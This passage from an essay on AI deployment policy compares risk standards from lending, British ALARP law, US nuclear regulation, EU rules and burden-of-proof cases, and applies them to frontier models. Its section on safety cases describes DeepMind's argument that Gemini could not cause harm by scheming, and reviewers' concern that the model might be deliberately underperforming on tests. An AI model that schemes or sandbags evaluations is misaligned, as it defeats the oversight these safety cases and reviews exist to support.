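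Like the monitor, a developer could also decide to apply the same method to future updates. An agreement on how to compare versions could be reused for each new pair if it also specified how much loss is acceptable.

Measuring harm is the hardest part of the lending method to apply to AI deployment. A lender makes thousands of decisions a week, and each one adds to the evidence about disparities. The monitor could calculate approval ratios for 100,000 applicants under every candidate model. For bioweapons attacks, an AI developer would have to rank its candidate models by a proxy such as the attack success rate.

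Searching through many candidates makes errors in that stand-in worse. Suppose a developer trains 200 equally safe versions, each with a true attack success rate of 4%, and tests each with 500 attacks. By chance alone, the best-looking version will probably score 2% or less. The developer would choose that version and report that the risk had been halved, even though it is no safer than the others. Testing it again with new attacks would expose the mistake.

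The monitor required any improvement in disparities to be statistically significant, a standard that no safeguard against rare catastrophes could meet. Its rule also didn't account for how much harm an alternative would prevent. Model 4 would have helped Black applicants much more than Model 2, but it failed because its error was five points outside the band. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders make an exception for an unusually large benefit. The main rule for catastrophic misuse would have to include that exception.

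The lending method therefore suits harms that are frequent enough to measure, such as flattery or worse answers for people who write in Thai. A developer can test for these in thousands of conversations with each candidate model and choose based on the results.

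## How engineering weighs safety against cost

The operator of a nuclear reactor has to decide how much to spend on preventing an accident that will probably never happen. Safety regulators can set a limit on risk that operators must meet whatever the cost, and they can require further precautions until the cost becomes unreasonable. Britain and the United States do both, but they disagree about what cost is unreasonable.

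### Gross disproportion

In the 1940s, a section of underground roadway in a British mine collapsed and killed a man named Edwards. The mine's owner, the National Coal Board, was legally required to keep its roadways secure unless it could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, as the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts.

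In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner could omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Under the American Hand formula, by contrast, an owner can omit a precaution as soon as its burden exceeds the expected harm it would prevent.

In 1974 Parliament made "so far as is reasonably practicable" the general standard for British employers. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive or HSE, applies the same test when a rule requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may refuse a safety measure only if

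cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit of a safety measure is the money value of the harm it prevents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never fixed how far the cost can exceed the benefit before a measure may be rejected, but its staff use rules of thumb that go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The cost can be up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones.

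HSE defends this bias towards safety partly because it compensates for imprecise estimates. Another argument for it is fairness, since the company keeps the money it saves while other people face the danger. *ALARP*, a paper on the conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, points out the economists' objection that a regulator using such a factor can require measures that cost substantially more than they are worth. The same money might protect more people elsewhere, although a company that avoids the expense is unlikely to spend the savings that way.

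The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is also a little shaky. *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act, as the safety magazine SHP notes. HSE still uses the test, although Lord Mance criticised it in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) as an unjustified addition to the words of the statute.

HSE lets a company count lost production as a cost, but the company must subtract any savings. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, because it wants competitors to face the same standard. If several measures pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk. HSE makes an exception if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depends on the riskier design, but expects such cases to be rare. Exceptions would become common if a developer could qualify just by declaring that selling the most capable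 model was the essence of its business.

### Three bands of risk

The gross disproportion test alone would allow a very dangerous activity to continue if making it safer were expensive enough. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE therefore divided risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
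| Tolerable | In between | Reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually no further action, unless a reasonable measure is available |

The three bands are set by policy rather than by law. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures applies in all of them, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

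The upper limits rarely affect decisions because actual risks are usually well below them. Even in farming, forestry and fishing on shore, about 1 in 13,000 workers was killed at work in 1999–2000, compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

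That second limit is much more relevant to AI. Suppose a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed a million people. With eight billion people in the world, the risk to any one of them would be

(1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 8,000,000

which HSE would call broadly acceptable for an individual. Yet the chance of the event is five times the limit for an accident that kills 50. HSE designed the limit for industrial sites and would not necessarily apply it to anything else, but a regulator that borrowed only the individual figures would miss the worst risks from AI.

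### The worked example under the British rules

In the worked example, the safer version costs $30m in revenue and avoids $24m of harm:

$30m ÷ $24m = 1.25

Under a plain cost-benefit test, which uses a factor of 1, the company may keep selling the full version, but with a factor of 3 it must switch to the safer version. The table shows how the result changes if an incident costs more or less than $8m.

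| Harm per incident | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | 3.33 | Full version allowed | Full version allowed | Full version allowed |
| $4m | 2.50 | Full version allowed | Full version allowed | Safer version required |
| $8m | 1.25 | Full version allowed | Safer version required | Safer version required |
| $12m | 0.83 | Safer version required | Safer version required | Safer version required |

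HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that estimates for major accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A cost-to-benefit ratio slightly above the limit should therefore not convince an inspector that a company can refuse a safety measure. With a limit of 3, the safer version is still required unless the company has overestimated the harm by more than 2.4 times.

HSE counts only costs to the company, so the 1.5 points that customers lose would count only if they lowered its revenue. American product liability law instead counts mainly the costs to customers.

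The starting point can also affect the decision. Suppose the company had a middle version with two incidents a year and $990m in revenue. Moving from the middle version to the safer one would cost $20m and avoid $8m of harm, a ratio of 2.5. With a factor of 2, the company could stop at the middle version if it started there, but not if it started from the full version. HSE compares every option with the present situation or, for something not yet built, with an option already known to be reasonably practicable. The second comparison applies to a developer that has not released any version. If a rival already sells a comparable model with similar safeguards, that model would be a sensible starting point.

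A fixed limit, by contrast, applies regardless of cost. If a regulator allowed at most two serious incidents a year, the company couldn't sell the full version even if the safer one earned $500m less. The regulator would have to apply the limit to the expected rate, because the actual number varies by chance. A version that averages four incidents a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four, and a version that averages one will have three or more in about one year out of twelve.

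### The American two tiers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In 1985 it adopted a rule on *backfits*, the changes it orders at plants it has already approved, that left it free to consider cost in every case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The court added that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and that the NRC may consider cost when it requires more than adequate protection.

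The NRC rewrote the rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the following year. To order an improvement beyond adequate protection, it now had to show that the improvement would bring a "substantial increase" in safety and that this increase justified the cost. Britain has no equivalent of the first condition, so a cheap measure that makes a plant slightly safer can be compulsory there, even though the NRC could not have ordered it under this rule.

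Cutting serious incidents from four a year to one is surely substantial, but spending $30m to avoid $24m of harm isn't justified on those figures alone. A regulator applying the American rule would let the company sell the full version, unless four incidents a year fell short of adequate protection, in which case the $30m would be irrelevant. The decision therefore depends largely on which tier a measure belongs to, and the NRC has never defined adequate protection as a single number.

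### The dispute over filtered vents

During a severe accident in a boiling-water reactor, steam and hydrogen can build up inside the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in. Operators may have to vent the gas before the pressure damages the containment. At Fukushima in 2011 they had trouble opening the vents, and the delay led to hydrogen explosions, according to the president of an engineering firm quoted in Power Magazine. In 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents at American reactors with similar containments, as a matter of adequate protection. It then had to decide whether to require filters too, since vented gas can carry radioactive material into the surrounding area.

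The NRC staff paper *SECY-12-0157* (2012) gave the Commission four options. The Commission could leave the 2012 order as it was, require vents that would still work after the reactor core had melted, require filters on those vents as well, or do more research and develop a broader strategy for each plant. The staff recommended filters. The NRC estimated that each filter would cost up to $15m, according to Power Magazine, while others put the equipment at $30m or more. For 31 reactors, those figures come to $465m and $930m.

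The staff acknowledged that the benefits it could put a figure on did not cover the cost. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the chance of a severe accident at one reactor is 1 in 50,000 a year and the reactor will run for another 25 years. The chance of an accident in that time is 1 in 2,000, so a $15m filter pays for itself only if it would prevent

$15m × 2,000 = $30bn

of harm in an accident. With the British factor of 10 for high public risks, $3bn would be enough.

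The staff therefore relied on "the combination of quantitative and qualitative factors", according to a passage quoted by Pilgrim Watch, a local group that supported the filters. These qualitative factors included the importance of containment as the last barrier and doubts about the risk estimates. The NRC's advisory committee of outside experts preferred the fourth option.

In March 2013, the commissioners required vents that would work in a severe accident but gave the staff another year to study filters, as ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's recommendation, according to a campaign group's statement on Common Dreams (2013). In December 2014, the NRC refused to reconsider, Beyond Nuclear (2014) reports. The staff itself later concluded that a new rule was "not necessary", as quoted by Three Mile Island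 Alert, and the Commission dropped the idea in 2015.

The staff and the commissioners had the same estimates in 2013, but they disagreed about how far considerations that couldn't be quantified should make up for a shortfall in the estimated benefits. The staff gave these considerations more weight, which was reasonable because a calculation based on an unreliable accident rate can't be very reliable itself. But a regulator that lets them override any shortfall has more or less abandoned the cost test. A disproportion factor is cruder, but it at least sets in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable.

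AI companies face the same dispute over filters for bioweapons, whose benefits are just as hard to put a figure on.

### Two European wordings for products

European law on medical devices doesn't take the manufacturer's costs or lost revenue into account. The 2017 regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so a loss of benefit to patients can justify leaving a risk in place.

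The worked example passes easily if tasks solved measure the benefit and incidents measure the risk. The full version solves 80 of every 100 tasks and causes four incidents a year, a ratio of 20. The safer version has a ratio of 78.5, so the company would have to choose it whether that cost $30m or $300m.

Used alone, though, the ratio can favor a version that nobody would want. One that solved 10% of tasks and caused 0.1 incidents a year would have a ratio of 100, better than either of the other two. In practice, regulators judge benefits and risks without dividing one by the other, and a device must also achieve its manufacturer's intended performance. For the AI company, the 75% in its customers' contracts could serve as the intended performance.

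The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 9, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", add controls for those it can't eliminate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

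This wording mentions neither the provider's costs nor a benefit-risk ratio. It can't be meant quite literally, because a model that refuses every request is technically feasible and very safe. Article 9 also refers to an "appropriate balance" between requirements, which gives a provider some room, though it is unclear how much, to argue that a safer design performs too poorly. The provider makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. The article doesn't cover a general-purpose model like the one in the worked example until someone builds it into a high-risk system.

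### Bringing these rules to frontier AI

ALARP is easiest to apply to models that do a single task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models in safety-critical engineering, including neural networks. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and it also counts the benefits of using the model, so that engineers can compare the alternatives. If a model predicts when a bridge needs repairs, engineers know roughly how much harm a mistake would cause. That harm is harder to estimate for a chatbot, because its developer doesn't know what most of its users are doing with it.

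In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP to the most advanced models through the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They complain that AI researchers mostly write safety cases about the finished model. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers decisions from early design onwards and records what the company did about each remaining risk. Such a record would show whether a developer had considered a safer version while it was still cheap to build.

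A model with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction poses a difficulty, because the severity looks infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem by letting a company stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how, since an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. No finite cost could be disproportionate to reducing it, so a developer could never release the model. Someone first has to give the worst outcome a finite value or decide what probability is low enough to accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation regulators take the second approach, allowing failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

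AI companies have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting its risk tolerance, because its framework referred to "appropriate" or "acceptable" risk without defining either. The assessors recommended a maximum for each type of risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The EU's code of practice requires risk acceptance criteria.

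### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to all this is that nobody has reliable probabilities for new harms from AI. One of HSE's own examples shows how much depends on them. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and HSE values that harm at about £37m. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years:

£37.1m × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 25 ≈ £9,300

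With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3m. A chemical engineer can at least study the failure rates of valves and tanks, but there are no comparable records for AI-assisted bioweapons attacks.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, accepts a version of this objection. It doesn't use its risk framework for security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans and adapts in ways that can't be estimated numerically. Instead, it considers the government's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what an attack could do. Many of the worst risks from AI involve deliberate misuse, so people who want to copy nuclear safety rules should probably copy the security rules for those risks.

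Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. They mention *robust decision making*, which climate planners use to test each option against many possible futures, but it is largely untested for frontier AI. When HSE can't estimate a risk, it similarly constructs credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case if the uncertainty is great enough, and sets controls as if those scenarios might happen.

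The best reply to the objection is that choosing between two versions doesn't require exact probabilities. Suppose the full version in the worked example also has a yearly chance *p* of causing a $100bn catastrophe, and the safer version cuts that chance to a quarter. Ignoring the ordinary incidents, the expected harm avoided is

0.75 × *p* × $100bn = *p* × $75bn

With a factor of 10, the company must accept the $30m loss if

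$30m ÷ (*p* × $75bn) ≤ 10

*p* ≥ 1 in 25,000

One expert might put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, but both should choose the safer version. With a disproportion factor of 1, the threshold would be 1 in 2,500, and they would disagree about the decision. A large disproportion factor can therefore lead experts to the same decision in some cases where the evidence can't settle which estimate is right.

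This reply has limits. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would still keep the full version, and no experiment is likely to change that person's mind soon. People may also disagree about which version is safer. A filter against hacking stops some criminals but also some of the people who find and fix software weaknesses, so it could raise or lower the overall risk. The reply also does little to help a regulator apply a fixed limit, because knowing that one risk is smaller than another doesn't show whether it is below 1 in 5,000.

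Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) avoid most of these calculations by relying on good practice. If there is an accepted way to control a hazard, HSE expects a company to use it. The company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an alternative unless the alternative is at least as effective. HSE doesn't assume that an industry's usual practice is good practice. For AI, much of the good practice is only months old, but some is clear enough to use. Anthropic's newer filters against weapons requests need about 1% more computing, so a developer with an equally dangerous model and no such filters should have to explain why it doesn't use them.

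HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards, reduced the task to two questions for the operator: what more it could do to lower the risks, and why it had not done so. A developer can answer the first without any probabilities, by listing the safer versions it has built or could build. To answer the second, it needs an estimate of the harm, which can be rough if the safer version costs little but must be much better if it costs a lot.

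## Who must prove what

A developer that has to explain why it rejected a safer version may not have a good estimate of the harm, and its critics may not have one either. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, a phrase that covers three different things:

- the *burden of production*, a duty to come up with evidence
- the *burden of persuasion*, which settles who loses if the decider remains unconvinced
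- the *standard of proof*, which is how sure the decider has to be

The first two can fall to different parties. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended certain uses of two insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, after animal studies suggested a danger and residues were found in human tissue. The manufacturer, Velsicol, argued that the agency had to prove its case. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1976, ruling that EPA only had to produce enough evidence to suggest a hazard and that the manufacturer then had to establish that its product was safe, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977).

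American civil cases usually require a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means that a claim must be more likely true than false. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### When the evidence is thin

Suppose the company in the worked example sells both versions side by side for three months. The full version has one serious incident and the safer version has none. We would expect this result if the full version averaged four incidents a year and the safer version averaged one, but it would not be surprising if both averaged four. The result is only about 2.1 times as likely if the rates are four and one as it is if both are four.

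Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that the safety gain is real at 68%, and someone who started at 30% should put it at 48%. Under a preponderance standard, the first person would choose the safer version and the second would choose the full version, whichever side had the burden of persuasion. But a decider with no good reason to prefer either starting point can't say which explanation is more likely, and has to find against the side with the burden. That side would also lose under a stricter standard, such as 75% certainty, because neither person would be that sure of either explanation.

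If the counts after three years were twelve incidents and three, the ratio would be about 127 to 1. Both people would be almost certain, so the burden of proof would hardly matter. But few AI models stay on sale that long.

### How strong the proof should be

A simple rule follows from comparing the costs. Let L be the loss from switching to the safer version, G the harm avoided if the safety gain is real, *p* the probability that it is real, and k the extra weight given to safety, like the disproportion factor in British safety law. Switching is worthwhile if

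*p* × k × G > L

*p* > L ÷ (k × G)

In the worked example, L is $30m and G is $24m. With k = 1, the threshold is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25. No probability can exceed 1, so no proof could justify the safer version. With k = 3, the threshold is 30 ÷ 72, or about 0.42, and the first person's 68% is well above it.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. With k = 3, switching for a gain that isn't real wastes $30m. Failing to switch when the gain is real costs $72m in weighted harm but saves $30m, a net loss of $42m. The threshold is the first mistake's share of the total, 30 ÷ (30 + 42). A preponderance standard is right only when the two mistakes cost the same, which in this example happens at k = 2.5.

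The rule treats the gain as all or nothing. If the safer version might prevent one or two incidents instead of three, the decider should compare L with k times the average harm that version would avoid.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold. Suppose decisive evidence will arrive after three months, and the company will then choose the right version. If it starts with the safer version and the gain proves illusory, it loses a quarter of $30m, or $7.5m. If it starts with the full version and the gain proves real, the result depends on whether it can stop the harm by switching. If it can, it has caused only a quarter of the avoidable harm, and the threshold stays at 0.42. But if someone has copied the model's parameters, all three avoidable incidents may happen whatever the company does later. The threshold is then

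$7.5m ÷ (3 × $24m) ≈ 0.10

So about a one-in-ten chance that the gain is real would be enough. This argument holds only if the loss from switching is reversible too, but some customers who leave for a rival never come back. The decisive evidence must also arrive, and for a very rare catastrophe it may never do so.

### Drugs and dietary supplements

American law puts the burden of proof on opposite sides for two kinds of pill. The maker of a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) lets the FDA refuse a drug either because tests show that it is dangerous or because there is "insufficient information" to tell.

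Dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, need no approval. Under a 1994 law, the government must prove "each element" of its case that a supplement is unsafe, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Congress wanted to give people easier access to products that it thought might prevent disease and reduce medical bills.

Ephedra, a herbal stimulant taken for weight loss, tested the second system. The FDA proposed a dose limit in 1997 after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The General Accounting Office audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Dietary Supplements* (1999) objected that the proposed limit relied on only 13 reports. The FDA withdrew the proposal and did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after seven years of investigation. A manufacturer sued, and a trial judge ruled that the FDA had not proved that 10 mg or less a day was dangerous.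 The Tenth Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. Von Eschenbach* (2006).

The FDA's evidence on ephedra was thin partly because a manufacturer had no duty to report the health complaints it received. Over about five years, Metabolife International recorded 14,684 calls in which users of its ephedra product reported at least one health problem, according to GAO's *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (2003). The FDA had received 2,277 reports in ten years about all ephedra supplements combined. Metabolife's calls included 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths, although a call can't show that ephedra was the cause.

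Meanwhile, the FDA had banned some over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine, an active ingredient in ephedra, with another stimulant, but supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine remained on sale.

The government's burden was lighter than it sounds, though. The FDA explained in the Federal Register (2004) that it needed evidence of an unreasonable risk, not proof that ephedra had injured particular people. The Tenth Circuit also let the agency weigh that risk against ephedra's benefit, which was only modest, short-term weight loss.

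If the law treated AI models as drugs, the full version in the worked example would stay off the market until the company had justified its four incidents a year. If it treated them as supplements, the full version would go on sale at once, and an agency would have to build a case against it without access to the company's logs. Seven years is far too long for products that developers replace within months. A new AI model is more like a new supplement ingredient than like vitamin C, and even the supplement law is stricter about new ingredients. It counts them as unsafe if there is too little information for reasonable assurance of their safety.

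### *International Harvester* and the costs of error

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90% for the 1975 model year. A manufacturer could get a one-year delay if it established that the technology was not available and met several other conditions. Five manufacturers applied, and EPA refused them all in May 1972.

The evidence came from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which cars had to meet them. EPA adjusted the results using its own assumptions about fuel, wear and replacement parts, and predicted that the manufacturers could comply.

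In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof. The manufacturers had to produce the test data because they had it, and they had done so. EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable because the method was its own, but it did not convince the court. For Ford, EPA had predicted that emissions would fall by about a fifth as the car aged, while the National Academy of Sciences had assumed they would rise to two and a half times their early level. For General Motors, EPA had combined data on GM engines with data on catalytic converters tested mainly in Fords.

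The court chose the standard of proof by comparing the harm that each possible mistake would do. If EPA wrongly allowed the delay, new cars would be dirtier for one more year. The Academy expected this to have little effect on total emissions, since the 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. If EPA wrongly refused, manufacturers might be unable to sell their 1975 cars, and about one job in seven in the country depended on car production. The manufacturers therefore had to show only that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. The court thought EPA had demanded something close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

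This is roughly the L ÷ (k × G) rule without the algebra. The loss from insisting on cleaner cars could be very large and the gain from having them a year earlier was modest, so EPA needed good evidence that the manufacturers could build them.

An EPA official had argued that only one of the mistakes was reversible, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody could meet them but probably couldn't take back a delay once companies had relied on it. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would also cause harm. Ford seemed closer than General Motors to meeting them, and the cleaner cars drove less well. If EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute to rescue GM, Ford would have spent money on cars that customers liked less.

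The court sent the case back to EPA and suggested that the agency could allow the delay if the manufacturers met tighter interim limits. The court's method suits AI models well, but its result may not, because the delay had a fixed end and would have added a fairly predictable amount of pollution. The harm from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon has no fixed end and is hard to predict.

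### The case for making developers prove safety

People who run dangerous experiments normally have to show first that the risks are acceptable, and *Taking control* (2023) argues that AI developers should too. It objects to company policies that let development continue until tests find a dangerous ability. Under such a policy, a weak test helps the developer. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator set limits on risk and that developers present evidence that they are within those limits. This evidence could cover the model's answers, its internal workings, its training and the company's own operations.

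Probably the two best reasons for placing the burden of proof on the party creating a risk are that the damage may be irreversible and that this party may hold most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both reasons, drawing on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests.

Developers would usually meet this burden with a safety case. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm inside the company. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

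Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the argument's clarity but find serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said which employees would use the model and for what. The tests were only weak evidence of what Gemini could do in real use, and DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini was deliberately doing badly on them.

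The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460m in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample because a saboteur could presumably do on purpose what the company's staff did by accident. The Knight Capital loss is a weaker one because it was less than half of the $1bn that the reviewers counted as severe.

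The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticism may be too harsh.

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover design decisions as well as the finished model. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a choice the company has already made. A case that rests only on final tests also shifts much of the burden of proof back to critics, who have to find whatever the tests missed.

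A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer be true, because companies work under time pressure and can use AI to write coherent documents that nobody at the company really understands. They suggest testing whether the person who approves a release can explain and challenge the argument for it.

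### The case for making critics prove harm

Proving that a general-purpose model is safe may be impossible. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure, by the statistical rule of three, and that covers only one kind of failure. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), said that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". If no developer can meet this burden of proof, imposing it amounts to a ban. *Safety Features* still supports placing the burden on a government-scale project to build extremely capable AI, because the stakes would be so high.

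A ban would also have victims who are hard to identify, such as a patient who would have recovered with the help of a delayed model but will never know it. The victim of a released model, however, may well find out and complain. Congress had a similar concern about access when it wrote the supplement law, and the biologist who attacked Fable's filters made much the same argument about research.

This is a sensible default for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse. If a new model is irritating or a little too flattering, users will notice, and the developer can fix it. The default works badly for rare and severe harms, because the first good evidence of a problem may be a disaster.

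The argument that safety is impossible to prove is also weaker when a safer version exists, because the developer only has to show that the safer version would lose too much for the harm it would avoid, not that the full version is safe. Those two quantities, L and G, are much easier to estimate than every possible failure.

### Moving the burden when a safer version is known

Under a third approach, the developer may release a model until someone identifies a safer version, and must then justify not using that version. Safer alternatives play a similar role in trade disputes, injury suits and lending cases, although these differ on who must finally persuade the court. The pesticide rule is the closest match, except that it requires initial evidence of a hazard where this approach requires a safer version.

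A critic would first need some evidence that a safer alternative did roughly the same job. The alternative could be a rival's product, a published method or a version that the developer had tested itself. In the worked example, the three-month trial might be enough evidence. The company would then have to produce its test scores, revenue estimates and incident records, and the decision would favor the safer version if doubt remained.

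This seems the fairest of the three approaches for choosing between two versions, because the developer has to respond to a specific proposal instead of every possible concern. But it doesn't protect against a dangerous model that has no safer version, so it can't replace a fixed limit on catastrophic risk. It also works only if critics know what the alternatives are.

### Who has the evidence

The developer has the usage logs, the incident reports and the results for versions it never released. Customers know better than the developer how much a loss of 1.5 points would harm them, and governments may know more about who is planning an attack. The D.C. Circuit asked each side for the evidence it held. The same approach to AI would require developers to hand over their comparisons even where critics had the burden of persuasion. Such a duty would have given the FDA Metabolife's call records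 without changing who had to prove that ephedra was unsafe.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory disclosure. DeepMind received a detailed list of faults because it had published its argument, while companies that published nothing avoided such criticism. The reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A disclosure rule for every developer would remove that penalty for openness, and trusted reviewers could see the sensitive parts in confidence.

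### Would developers stop looking for safer versions?

If a developer must adopt any safer version it knows about, it has a reason not to look for one. American carmakers may have reacted this way to a 1965 federal law that required emission limits to be feasible with existing technology. A company that invented a better device could expect stricter limits. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, accusing them of conspiring to delay the development of emission controls.

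In the worked example, suppose the company has not yet built the safer version. A search would cost $2m and have a 60% chance of finding a version that the company would then have to sell, at a loss of $30m. The expected cost of looking is

$2m + 0.6 × $30m = $20m

A company that cared only about money would not search unless failing to search cost it more than $20m. That is not an especially large penalty for a company with revenue of $1,000m a year. If the full version were its only product, a rule that kept it off the market until the company had documented a proper search would cost the company that much in about a week.

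Congress used two other remedies in 1970. It set the emission limits in advance, regardless of what manufacturers had invented, and allowed a delay only to those that had made "all good faith efforts" to comply. An AI regulator could similarly reject the claim "we know of no safer version" from a developer that had not looked for one. The regulator would have to say how much searching is enough, which lenders have also asked to be told, and it could take into account safer versions that rivals already sell.

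## Who holds the decision on AI models now

When a company builds a frontier AI model, its chief executive usually decides whether the company has met the burden of proof, whatever that burden is. The European Commission can order a model off the market after its release, and the US government has forced one withdrawal without publishing its standard. Outside evaluators now work inside two frontier AI companies and can publish what they find, but they can't stop a release.

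### The companies

Twelve companies have published policies on severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most because those companies build the most capable models.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. The board of directors and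 the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case rests largely on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

The Trust has more power over who runs Anthropic than over which models it releases. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock and that the Trust elects a majority of the board. It could bring in directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but probably not in time to stop a particular model's release. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the chief executive and the officer will usually have approved the report before the review begins.

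They decide by weighing benefits against risks. Each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but Anthropic doesn't have to state how much risk a given benefit can justify. The first version of the policy was stricter on paper. It committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The chief executive and the officer also propose any changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

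OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on each major model and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and accepts any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members and can decide without its participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

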